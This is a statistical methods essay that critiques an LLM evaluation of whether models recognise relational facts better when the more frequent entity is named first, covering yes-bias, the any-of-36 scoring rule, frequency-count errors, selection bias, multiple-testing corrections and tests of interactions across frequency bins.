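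Other tests have found the same habit. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably". Most models favoured one answer whatever the question, some "Yes" and others "No". The researchers scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions where "Yes" is correct and questions where "No" is, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 beat chance by this measure. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that rephrasing a question as yes-or-no significantly changes models' answers in English, German and Polish.

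Testing a model on false facts as well as true ones shows how much of its acceptance rate is knowledge. In a side experiment, Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B, an open model, whether two names refer to the same thing, for example whether "NYT" is an initialism for *The New York Times*. The model said yes to 33.4% of the true pairs and 28.9% of the false pairs, so the first figure alone would overstate its knowledge.

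Pairing cancels a model's general tendency to answer "Yes", which affects both orders, but that tendency still limits how large the gap between them can be. If putting the frequent name first doubles the odds of a "Yes", acceptance rises by 17 points from a starting rate of 50%, by 5 points from 88.8% and by only 3 points from 3.2%. Models can therefore have different gaps even if order has the same effect on the odds.

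Pairing doesn't cancel a model's readiness to agree if that readiness depends on the order. A model may rate any sentence as more plausible when it starts with a famous name, whether or not the fact is true. The gap between orders would then be real, but it wouldn't show that the model recognises facts better in one order. To separate the two, a tester could link each frequent entity to a wrong partner, ask about these false pairs in both orders and subtract their gap from the gap for true facts. He and colleagues' design can't distinguish better recognition from a greater readiness to agree.

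### Counting any of 36 attempts as a success

He and colleagues' rule passes a model on a fact if it accepts any one of up to 36 versions of the question, which gives it many chances to pass. If each version had an independent 2% chance of a stray "Yes", a model with no knowledge would pass 52% of facts with 36 versions. The real inflation is smaller because answers to versions of one question are related, but those answers still often differ. Nishida and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name used for the subject, and the model got exactly one question right in 23.7% of pairs. It scored 49% with the usual name, and their counts imply that accepting a right answer under either name would have raised the score to 53%.

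The number of attempts also varies, because an entity with only one recorded name gets only one attempt. Well-known entities tend to have more names, so part of the rise in accuracy from rare to frequent bins may come from extra attempts.

The any-of-36 rule gives both orders the same number of attempts, so it favours neither, but it distorts the size of the gap between them, and pairing can't correct that. If the 36 versions are independent, a model that accepts 2% of versions forward and 1% backward would pass 52% and 30% of facts, so a gap of 1 point becomes 21. A model that accepts 20% and 10% of versions would pass nearly every fact in both orders, and its gap would shrink from 10 points to 2. Reporting the share of versions accepted alongside the any-of-36 result would show how much the rule widens or narrows the gap.

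### Errors in the frequency counts

He et al. counted names in Dolma with a text search, which does not distinguish between things that share a name. Every mention of "Lincoln" counts towards the English city, the capital of Nebraska and the president, so an obscure place with a common name can end up in the most frequent bin.

Entity linking, which uses a program to decide which entity each mention refers to, avoids some of these errors but can shrink the test. Nishida and colleagues used it to count names in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and dropped every question whose names the program never found. This left 2,112 of their 14,672 facts.

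The choice of text also affects the counts. He et al. counted in version 1.7 of Dolma. For the OLMo 2 models, Nishida et al. instead used OLMo Mix 1124, which they identify as the mixture for the first stage of their training. The Dolma counts may therefore be only approximate, even for OLMo2-32B and OLMo2-13B.

Both orders of a fact are in the same cell, so a wrong count can't create a gap between them. However, if a rare town is miscounted as frequent, the cell contains facts without the contrast it is supposed to test, and the gap will usually be too small. Wrong counts also blur the differences between bins, and pairing within a cell doesn't correct this.

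### Facts that do not represent the population

The facts in a database are those that volunteers chose to record. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact formula for the resulting error. Let *f* be the share of the population that the data cover, σ the standard deviation of the score, and *r* the correlation, across the whole population, between a fact's score and whether the data include it. The difference between the average in the data and the true average is then

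*r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The number of facts affects the error only through the share of the population they cover. In a random sample, *r* is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows, so the error behaves like ordinary sampling error. If the sample is not random, *r* can stay the same however large the data set becomes.

Meng's best-known example is a set of surveys taken before the 2016 US presidential election, with about 2.3 million responses in total, or 1% of eligible voters. A correlation of about 0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump reduced the surveys' accuracy to that of a random sample of about 400 people.

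Suppose the 12,718 "borders with" facts were a tenth of all such links and 10% of them were discordant, so σ is about 0.32. A correlation of 0.02 would then shift the gap by 1.9 points, while the standard error for a random sample of that size would be 0.3 points. The cell would be about as informative as 280 randomly chosen facts.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, show how much the choice of facts can matter. They built a second version of the LAMA test with the same 41 relations and a similar number of facts. A few common answers dominate in LAMA, whereas the new version has an equal number of facts for every answer to a relation. BERT-large's average score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new version, though its predictions hardly changed. It had done well on LAMA largely because the answers it tended to give were also the common ones.

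Pairing helps if selection affects both orders equally. For example, volunteers may record mainly famous couples, which raises accuracy in both directions. The remaining error depends on whether the recorded facts have an unusual gap between the two orders, not on whether they are unusually easy. The correlation may then be smaller, but pairing doesn't guarantee this. Messing calls the problem coverage error and notes that variance estimates can't reveal it.

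### Comparing a condition with itself

Some of these errors show up in a null comparison, in which testers compare a condition with itself and treat any difference as noise.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this method to check a test for changes in models' tendencies, such as seeking more resources than a task needs. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question on resource-seeking twice, with some randomness in word choice. The difference between the two sets of answers averaged 0.6 points across configurations and was typically about 3 points in size. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the 5% expected by chance, so the intervals were about the right width for this kind of noise.

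A null comparison covers only the sources of noise that vary in it. When the same unmodified model ran on different server instances, its results varied by up to about 3 points. According to the study, differences of that size between instances should not be read as real changes.

Repeating a test with greedy decoding reveals little, although Messing cites a study in which accuracy had a standard deviation of up to nine points from differences in computing infrastructure alone. A better null comparison for He and colleagues' test would be to draw two random sets of names for each entity and ask the forward question with both. If far more than 5% of cells were starred as significant, the choice of names would be adding noise that McNemar's test ignores. To check the noise from wording, the tester would instead measure the gap between the two orders again with new paraphrases.

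The high-to-high rows cannot replace a null comparison, because any links that appear there in both directions cancel out and hide the noise.

A null comparison can't detect an error that both runs share. A model that answers "Yes" to everything would show zero difference between runs, and only questions about false facts would reveal this.

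## Testing many relations and bins at once

When there is no true difference, a test at the 0.05 level still gives a significant result about one time in twenty. He et al. ran 56 tests per model and starred results based on their individual p-values, without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the 56 differences were real, we would expect 56 × 0.05 = 2.8 false stars. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false star would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁶, or about 94%.

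The expected number of false stars is 2.8 whether or not the tests are independent, but the 94% chance of at least one assumes independence. Wikidata5M probably records many links twice, so each test in the high-to-low setting has a near copy in the low-to-high setting. If the copies were exact and the pairs of frequent entities always cancelled out, each model would have only 24 distinct tests, and the chance of at least one false star would be 71%. The false stars would also come in pairs, one in each setting.

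OLMo2-32B has 35 stars and OLMo2-13B has 40, far more than chance would produce. Most of them therefore mark real gaps, but it is hard to tell which ones.

Correcting for multiple tests is useful even if no true gap is exactly zero, because a starred gap can have the wrong sign. In 56 independent tests of gaps very close to zero, the chance of at least one such error would be about 76%. Corrections that limit false positives also limit these errors.

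### Choosing the family

A family is the set of tests over which a researcher controls an error rate. The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false positive among them. The simplest way to keep it under 5% is to use 0.05 divided by the number of tests as the significance threshold for each test, so the threshold depends on which tests the researcher includes in the family.

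| Family | Tests | Threshold for each p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One relation in one model | 14 | 0.0036 |
| One model | 56 | 0.0009 |
| The whole paper | 224 | 0.0002 |

Treating each relation as its own family of tests suits a reader who cares only about siblings, because tests on borders don't make the significance threshold for siblings stricter. However, the paper then has 16 families, each with a 5% risk of at least one false positive. If the families were independent and no gap were real, the chance of at least one false positive in the paper would be 56%.

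Treating each model's tests as a separate family matches how people read the tables, since each model has its own table. It also keeps one model's significance results from changing when a paper adds another model. But it allows an author with four models to highlight whichever one gave the clearest result.

A family of all 224 tests prevents that, and the paper's main conclusion concerns language models in general. But OLMo2-32B's results then have to meet a threshold four times as strict because the study includes three other models, even though its own data are the same. The family also includes 32 tests on pairs of frequent entities, where the theory predicts no gap. If those controls were left out and each model were treated as its own family, each would have 48 tests and a threshold of 0.00104, which every three-star result passes automatically.

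*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which studies a test of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with the user), corrects its results under three definitions of the family. One result, an interaction involving position, fails when the family contains every comparison in the paper, but the verdict changes when the family contains one primary test per model for each of the two problems under study. The paper adopts the narrower family, arguing that the wider one counts a replication as a new test and gives a control the same weight as a main claim. That argument is reasonable, but researchers who choose a family after seeing the p-values could pick one that gives the verdict they want. Reporting all three versions, as this paper does, shows readers which results depend on the choice.

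Choosing the family of tests in advance avoids the problem. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies how models give in when users push back, registered a family of four McNemar's tests before the analysis. It counts only results from the four models named in the registration as confirmatory and reports results from models added later as exploratory.

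The claim is the best guide to which tests belong in the family. If any one of several tests could have been reported as the main finding, all of them belong in it. If the claim requires every test to be significant, no correction is necessary, for the same reason that the two one-sided tests for equivalence need none. For example, "the order of the names matters in at least one cell" needs a correction over all the cells, while "the order matters in all three bins for spouses" needs none.

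### Four correction procedures

All four procedures start with *m* p-values and an error rate α, usually 0.05. Three of them also sort the p-values from smallest to largest.

**Bonferroni's method** declares a result significant if its p-value is at most α/*m*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most *m* × α/*m* = α. This is true however the tests depend on one another. The method is stricter than necessary when many of the effects are real, or when the tests tend to succeed and fail together.

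**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee under the same conditions, but its threshold loosens as it goes:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/*m*.
2. If it passes, compare the next with α/(*m* − 1), the one after that with α/(*m* − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and declare only the earlier ones significant.

To see why this works, suppose that *N* of the null hypotheses are true. The chance that any of their p-values is at most α/*N* is no more than α. If none is, the method stops at the first true null hypothesis it reaches, because at most *m* − *N* results can have passed before it, which makes the threshold there α/*N* or lower. Holm's method finds every result significant that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, so Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes it as a uniform improvement. Bonferroni's main remaining advantage is that it converts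 easily into confidence intervals.

**The Benjamini-Hochberg method** controls the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It works as follows:

1. Find the largest rank *i* whose p-value is at most *i*α/*m*.
2. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

With *m* tests, a cutoff of *t* lets through at most about *mt* false positives. If *i* results pass, the estimated false share is *mt*/*i*, and the method uses the loosest cutoff that keeps this share at or below α. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or satisfy a condition called positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that a small p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes the other p-values tend to be larger.

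The **Benjamini-Yekutieli method**, published in 2001, controls the false discovery rate under any kind of dependence between the tests. It divides each Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. For 56 tests the sum is 4.6, so each threshold is less than a quarter as large.

The next table applies the four methods to a set of p-values from one of Hemerik's examples, with α = 0.05. The columns give the threshold at each rank.

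| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Significant results | | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Without correction, three of the four p-values would be starred as significant. Bonferroni's method leaves one significant, and the Benjamini-Yekutieli method leaves none, even though it controls a weaker error rate. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method is always stricter than Bonferroni's for the smallest p-value, and with 56 tests it becomes more lenient only from the fifth-smallest on.

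Controlling the false discovery rate allows some errors in exchange for more findings. In Hemerik's analysis of 279 p-values for characteristics that might affect house prices, Holm's method kept 36 and the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which controls this rate, kept 58. A 5% rate limits the expected share of false results in the whole list, not in each part of it. If 20 of 40 significant results are for the spouse relation and are certainly real, any false ones are among the other 20, where the false share could be about 10%.

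### The two OLMo tables after correction

The two OLMo models have the following marks.

| Model | *** | ** | * | NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-32B | 32 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 5 | 11 | 16 |

A star gives only a range for the p-value, so the number of results that remain significant after correction is often known only as a range. In the next table, each model's 56 tests form one family.

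| Method | OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35 | 40 |
| Bonferroni | at most 32 | at most 24 |
| Holm | 32 to 34 | 24 to 29 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 34 or 35 | 29 to 40 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 32 to 34 | 24 to 29 |

Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/56, or about 0.0009, just below the three-star threshold of 0.001. Only three-star results can pass, so the 16 one- and two-star results of OLMo2-13B fail. Once the 24 three-star results have passed, Holm's threshold rises to about 0.0016, which a two-star result could meet but a one-star result could not. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold at rank 40 is 0.036. If the largest p-value among OLMo2-13B's one-star results is below that, all 40 starred results remain significant.

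The choice of correction method therefore matters little for the larger model, where it affects at most three results, but it could affect 16 of 40 for the smaller one. Readers can't narrow these ranges from stars alone, but with exact p-values they could apply any correction method to any family of tests.

The dependence between these tests is probably harmless. When two settings contain the same links, their gaps have opposite signs but their two-sided p-values are nearly the same, so the p-values rise and fall together. Hemerik notes that the Benjamini-Hochberg method often controls the false discovery rate in practice, especially with two-sided p-values. The formal condition that guarantees this control is hard to check for tests that share facts, templates and entities, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli method is safer if the paper's conclusions depend on results with the weaker significance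 stars.

None of the corrections removes trivial differences. OLMo2-13B's 0.9-point gap for "borders with" has a p-value of about 0.00001, calculated from the lowest chi-square that the published accuracies allow. The Bonferroni threshold over all 224 tests is 0.0002, so the gap remains significant under the strictest correction available. The same model's gaps of 3.4 and 3.0 points for siblings are not significant after Bonferroni correction, even when it covers only 56 tests.

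Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix p-values that are too small to begin with. If facts about the same place depend on one another, the "borders with" result could lose its significance over 224 tests at a design effect of only 1.4. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows how the correction method and dependence between records can both affect results. The paper selects decision rules for evaluating language models by testing each rule's error against a limit. When all records were counted as independent, Holm's method admitted a rule that Bonferroni's excluded. When the effective sample size was assumed to be only 75% of the number of records, Holm's method gave the same selection as Bonferroni's.

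### How many relations show the effect

Researchers often summarise a table by counting its stars, for example "the effect is significant for three of four relations". Dependence and multiple testing make such a count unreliable as an estimate of how many relations have a real effect. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend a method that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed for this question. It tests whether an effect holds in at least *u* of *N* cases:

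1. Compute one p-value for each relation, and sort them.
2. For each *u*, multiply the *u*-th smallest p-value by *N* − *u* + 1.
3. Starting from *u* = 1, continue until a product exceeds 0.05.
4. Report the last *u* that passed as the minimum number of relations with a real effect.

If only *u* − 1 relations had a real effect, at least one of the *u* smallest p-values would belong to a relation without one. Bonferroni's argument limits the chance that any of the *N* − *u* + 1 relations without an effect has a p-value this small. The chance of reporting too high a number is therefore at most 5%, whatever the dependence between relations. The reported number always equals the number of relations that Holm's method declares significant, so the same calculation also identifies them.

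A second version uses Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of p-values, to combine the *u*-th smallest p-value and all larger ones. It can detect several weak effects that point the same way, but it is valid only if the relations are independent.

Suppose four relations have p-values of 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.40. Three are individually significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni version multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of relations, which gives 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. This exceeds 0.05, so the test does not establish that even one relation has an effect. Fisher's version establishes that at least two do, if the relations are independent.

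Dror and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100 independent datasets on which two systems were equally good. Counting significant results produced at least one false positive in 96.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for the Bonferroni version and 2.1% for Fisher's. The theoretical rates are 99.4% for counting and 4.9% for Bonferroni, so the simulated rates are somewhat low, but the contrast between the two methods is right. When some of the datasets were correlated, the false positive rate was 23.4% for Fisher's version and 4.6% for Bonferroni's.

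Counting significant results can also underestimate the number of real differences. In a comparison of two syntactic parsers, one scored higher on all seven types of text, but only two of the differences were significant. Four of the other five p-values were between 0.08 and 0.10. Fisher's version supported a real advantage on at least five types, and Bonferroni's on at least one.

The next table shows the results of the Bonferroni version for the four relations in the rarest high-to-low bin with the question template. An effect counts only if the forward order did better, as the theory predicts, so a gap in the opposite direction gets a p-value of 1.

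| Model | Relations with a star | Minimum number with the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-32B | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 2 |

Most of these p-values are so small that they remain significant after the correction. The two counts differ for Llama and Qwen because their starred "borders with" effects are in the wrong direction, which a count of stars doesn't show.

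There are also far fewer relations than tests. OLMo2-13B's 40 stars come from four relations, each tested up to 14 times on overlapping facts, so they can't show that the effect holds in more than four. A researcher who represents a relation by the smallest p-value from its 14 tests needs to multiply that p-value by 14 before step 1.

### Why the largest gaps are usually too large

After testing many cells, authors tend to discuss the cells with the largest gaps or with significance stars. Both choices favour cells where sampling error happened to increase the gap. Suppose all 56 cells had a true gap of 2 points and a standard error of 1 point, and the tests were independent. The largest observed gap would average about 4.3 points, more than twice the true value.

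Selecting cells by significance has a similar effect, because a small cell is significant only when its observed gap is large. The next table assumes a true gap of 1 point and 10% discordant facts.

| Facts in the cell | Smallest observed gap that earns a star (points) | Chance of a star | Average gap among results starred in the right direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744 | 2.3 | 14% | 2.9 |
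| 5,000 | 0.9 | 61% | 1.3 |
| 12,718 | 0.5 | 95% | 1.0 |

In the smallest cell, the average starred gap is nearly three times the true one. In the largest cell, nearly every result gets a star, so looking only at starred results exaggerates the gap very little. This is a reason to trust the size of the 0.9-point "borders with" gap more than that of the 3.0-point sibling gap, which comes from a cell of 744 facts.

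The stricter the significance threshold, the more the results that pass it exaggerate the true gap. With Bonferroni's correction over 224 tests, the observed gap in a cell of 744 facts must be at least about 4.3 points to pass. If the true gap were 1 point, any result that passed would overstate it at least fourfold.

Quoting only the largest of several results exaggerates very large effects much less than smaller ones. OLMo2-32B's gaps for spouses in the rarest bin are 23.1, 24.3, 25.9 and 26.4 points across the two settings and two templates, so quoting only the largest would overstate their average by about 1.5 points. He et al. report the whole range.

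One remedy is to widen every interval so that all of them are likely to be right at once, including the one an author chooses to highlight. For 56 tests, Bonferroni's method requires 99.91% intervals, which extend 3.3 standard errors to each side instead of the two for an ordinary 95% interval. For 224 tests, they extend 3.7. At this width, the interval for the 0.9-point gap runs from about 0.1 to 1.6 points, which still excludes zero and lies inside a margin of 2 points.

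To correct the estimates, which wider intervals leave unchanged, researchers can choose the interesting cells using half of the facts and estimate the gaps using the other half, keeping all facts about one entity in the same half. The low-to-high setting can't replace the second half for a cell chosen from the high-to-low setting, because it probably contains the same links. Partial pooling draws extreme estimates towards the average of the other cells and doesn't require splitting the data.

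### What recent papers do

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested whether models answer exam questions differently when told to act as, for example, a man or a woman. They ran 720 McNemar's tests, one for each combination of ten persona pairs, four models and 18 subjects, with 100 questions per subject. Only five differences were significant, far fewer than the 36 expected by chance if each test had a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, probably because too few answers changed between personas for many of the tests to reach significance.

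They then applied Bonferroni's correction, and two results remained significant. They multiplied each p-value by the number of pairs in its group of personas, which is one for sex, three for type of migrant and six for ethnicity, because they did not intend to compare across groups. Correcting within such small groups still allows about 11 false positives across the 720 tests, so these two results are weak evidence of any difference. The paper reasonably describes the differences as negligible and mostly random.

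*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) tests how well 17 models identify relations between word meanings, such as opposites or parts of a whole. It applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli method to 1,436 tests at a false discovery rate of 1%. For that many tests, this is as strict as Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.13%. The caution makes sense because each model appears in many comparisons, so the tests are far from independent.

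The correction method allows for dependence between tests, but not among the scores within a test. Each test compares 25 scores per relation, one for each ordered pair of five languages, and all 25 come from the same set of meanings. The test treats them as independent observations, so its p-values may be too small even before correction.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) corrected for the largest family of tests, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg method to all 166 in the paper. Of these, 77 remained significant, with p-values up to 0.0228. At a 5% false discovery rate, typically no more than about four of the 77 would be false positives. The Bonferroni threshold for the same family would be 0.0003.

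Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Arawjo also simulated 11 correction strategies for evalstats, a software package for tests with fewer than 100 items. Bonferroni's method was needlessly strict in this setting because the comparisons share items. For example, comparing every pair among the 40 combinations of eight models and five prompts takes 780 tests on the same questions.

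Arawjo recommends two alternatives. Shaffer's procedure uses the logical links between comparisons. If systems A and B differ, a third system C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the other two comparisons can have a true null hypothesis. Holm's method would still allow for two. Shaffer's procedure doesn't help with a table like the one from He and colleagues, where a gap in one cell doesn't logically imply anything about a gap in another.

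The Romano-Wolf procedure, which Arawjo recommends for 30 or more items, would be more useful because it measures the dependence between tests by resampling the data. A simplified, one-step version for the 224 tests would work as follows:

1. For each fact, toss a coin. On heads, swap the fact's forward and backward verdicts in every test that includes it, for both templates, all four models and any reversed copy of the link.
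2. Recompute *z* for all 224 tests and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the value that only 5% of the rounds exceed as the threshold.

Duplicate tests rise and fall together in every round of coin tosses, so they don't make the threshold stricter. Bonferroni's method requires a *z* of 3.69 for 224 tests. If every link were in the database twice, only about 96 distinct tests would remain, and the threshold would fall to about 3.46, or lower if the templates and models tend to agree. Tossing one coin for all the facts about a frequent entity would also account for clustering among those facts. The calculation requires the verdict on each fact, which the published tables do not contain.

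## Whether a difference changes from one frequency bin to the next

He et al. report that the advantage of putting the more frequent name first "tends to diminish" as the rarer entity becomes more common. Their example is the sibling relation in OLMo2-32B, in the high-to-low setting with the question template. The gap is 11.1 points for entities with up to 1,000 mentions, 4.8 points for 1,000 to 10,000 mentions, and 0.7 points for 10,000 to 100,000. The first two gaps are marked with three stars, and the third is not significant.

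Showing that the gap changed between bins requires a test of the **interaction**, the difference between the differences. The missing stars don't prove that the effect faded, because each bin's test only compares that bin's gap with zero.

### Why a lost star is not a lost effect

Gelman and Stern (2006) give the standard warning in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first estimate is significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the studies may well be measuring the same effect.

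The problem also arises when the p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 from two identical experiments. Most readers would see no evidence of an effect in the first and strong evidence in the second. The *z* values are 1.28 and 2.81, a difference of 1.53. The standard error of the difference between two *z* values is √2, so the p-value for the difference is about 0.28.

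Researchers often conclude that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that authors whose experiments covered both sexes and a treatment tested for an interaction only 29% of the time. The others mostly noted that one sex had a p-value below 0.05 and the other did not. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which oxytocin raised the amount people handed over in a trust game (p = 0.04) but not in a similar game without trust (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin acts specifically on trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

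Arnett and Bergen had found that language models predict text less well in agglutinative languages, which build words from long chains of parts, than in fusional languages, which pack several meanings into one ending. When a t-test on another set of models, called Goldfish, was not significant, they concluded that those models lacked the gap. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects that a real gap can also produce a high p-value, and that Arnett and Bergen never reported the same t-test for the earlier models, although they had the data.

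### Testing the change directly

If two bins have gaps *g*₁ and *g*₂ with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the test for a change is

*z* = (*g*₁ − *g*₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The formula assumes that facts in different bins are unrelated. But a famous person with one obscure sibling and one better-known sibling would appear in both bins, so a careful analysis would use standard errors clustered by person.

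The sibling gaps of 4.8 and 0.7 points come from cells of 887 and 744 facts. If 15% of the facts in each cell are discordant, the gaps have standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points, and their difference has a standard error of 1.9. The change of 4.1 points then has a *z* of about 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.03.

However, the stars do not narrow down the unpublished discordant counts enough to show whether the change is significant. The accuracies and stars allow between 43 and 169 discordant facts among the 887 in one cell and between 7 and 239 among the 744 in the other, so *z* could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.2. The change is significant if the discordant share is below about 18% in both cells. The next table compares all three pairs of bins.

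| Bins compared | Change in the gap (points) | *z* if 15% are discordant | Lowest possible *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1K and 1K–10K | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 1K–10K and 10K–100K | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0–1K and 10K–100K | 10.4 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The published accuracies are therefore enough to show that the gap is smaller in the most common bin than in the rarest, as He and colleagues say. The step where the significance stars disappear is the least certain. A Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons would require a *z* of 2.4, and that step would fall short if 15% of facts are discordant.

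The gap can also change between bins when the number of stars does not. For spouses, the same model's gaps are 25.9, 17.9 and 9.0 points from the rarest bin to the most common, all with three stars. The gap falls by about two-thirds across the bins, and the *z* for that change is at least 4.4.

Stars are enough to establish a change between two bins only when the two gaps are significant in opposite directions. Each gap is then more than 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero, so the gaps are more than 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂) apart, and SE₁ + SE₂ is larger than the standard error of the change, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With the statement template, Llama3.1-8B favours the backward order by 3.2 points in the rarest high-to-low "borders with" bin (three stars) and the forward order by 1.9 points in the next bin (two stars). The gap between orders therefore differs significantly between those bins, as long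 as the facts are independent.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety test in English and Korean, shows how to report an interaction. For each of 14 models, it measures how much switching the language changes the results, separately for scenarios that concern the United States and those that concern South Korea. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, reported in percentage points. The p-values come from resampling the tasks 1,000 times, with a Bonferroni correction for the 14 tests.

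The paper then tests whether the interaction has the same direction across models. It was positive in 10 of the 14 (p = 0.18), so the data do not establish a general pattern, even though some individual models show the effect. The paper also notes that two of the four Korean-developed models show it. Claiming that these four models differ from one another would require another test.

### How many facts a change takes

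Suppose two bins have *n* facts each and the scores in both have standard deviation σ. The average gap over the two bins has a standard error of σ/√(2*n*). The difference between the gaps has a standard error of σ√2/√*n*, which is twice as large. Detecting a change as large as the average gap therefore takes four times as many facts as detecting the average gap itself, and detecting a change half that size takes 16 times as many.

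If 15% of facts are discordant, detecting a true change of 4.1 points with 80% power takes about 1,400 facts in each bin. Detecting a change of 2 points takes about 3,900 per bin even if only 10% are discordant. Among He and colleagues' relations, only "borders with" has that many facts in every bin.

The risk of missing an effect is greater in Giordano and Razniewski's open-ended test. In a side experiment, they sorted entities by their number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each of three buckets: fewer than 20 statements, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. They measured recall as the share of 1,000 reference facts per bucket that a model generated without being asked for them. GPT-5.4's recall rose with popularity, from 24.2% to 28.5% to 38.7%. Llama 4 Scout's was 7.5%, 5.9% and 8.1%. Giordano and Razniewski call the effect of popularity "model-dependent" and suggest that it leaves Llama's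 behaviour largely unaffected, but they report no significance test.

The 1,000 facts in a bucket come from 200 entities, about five per entity. If outcomes for the same entity have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the facts are equivalent to about 560 independent ones. At GPT-5.4's level of recall, the experiment would then have 80% power only for differences of at least about 7 points between buckets. GPT-5.4's 4.3-point rise from the least popular bucket to the middle one would have a *z* of 1.6. Its 14.5-point rise from the least to the most popular bucket would still be clearly significant.

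Llama's rise of 0.6 points has a 95% interval of about −2.6 to 3.8 points under the same assumption. The upper end would be half of its starting recall, so its proportional growth could be similar to GPT-5.4's 60%. The two models' gains with popularity differ significantly in percentage points (*z* of about 4.4) but not as proportions of their starting recall (*z* of about 1.7).

### Points or odds

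The choice of scale can reverse a trend. The next table gives each gap in percentage points and as an odds ratio (the forward odds of acceptance divided by the backward odds). All rows use the high-to-low setting and the question template.

| Relation and model | Points, 0–1K | Points, 1K–10K | Points, 10K–100K | Odds ratio, 0–1K | Odds ratio, 1K–10K | Odds ratio, 10K–100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
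| Sibling, OLMo2-32B | 11.1 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Spouse, OLMo2-32B | 25.9 | 17.9 | 9.0 | 2.98 | 2.31 | 1.55 |
| Twinned towns, OLMo2-13B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.17 | 2.39 | 1.67 |
| Borders with, OLMo2-13B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

For siblings and spouses, the effect shrinks both in points and as an odds ratio. For "borders with", it grows in points but shrinks as an odds ratio. The rise from 0.9 to 1.5 points could easily be noise, since its *z* is at most about 1.3. The fall in the odds ratio from 1.42 to 1.08 has a *z* of at least about 2.6 if the facts are independent.

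The gap in accuracy can grow while the odds ratio shrinks because the overall accuracy changes so much. A small gap is roughly the logarithm of the odds ratio times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average accuracy. From the rarest bin to the most common one, *p* rises from about 3% to 29%, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) eight times as large. The logarithm of the odds ratio falls to about a fifth of its value, so the gap still grows.

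Percentage points remain the right scale for counting extra acceptances, which number 15 per 1,000 facts in the common bin and nine per 1,000 in the rare one. Odds ratios are better for judging whether an influence weakens across bins with different accuracies, because they allow for accuracy being limited to between 0% and 100%. He and colleagues explain the asymmetry by such an influence, which is how strongly the training text favours one order. The odds ratio therefore suits their explanation better, and for "borders with" it supports their claim that the asymmetry diminishes.

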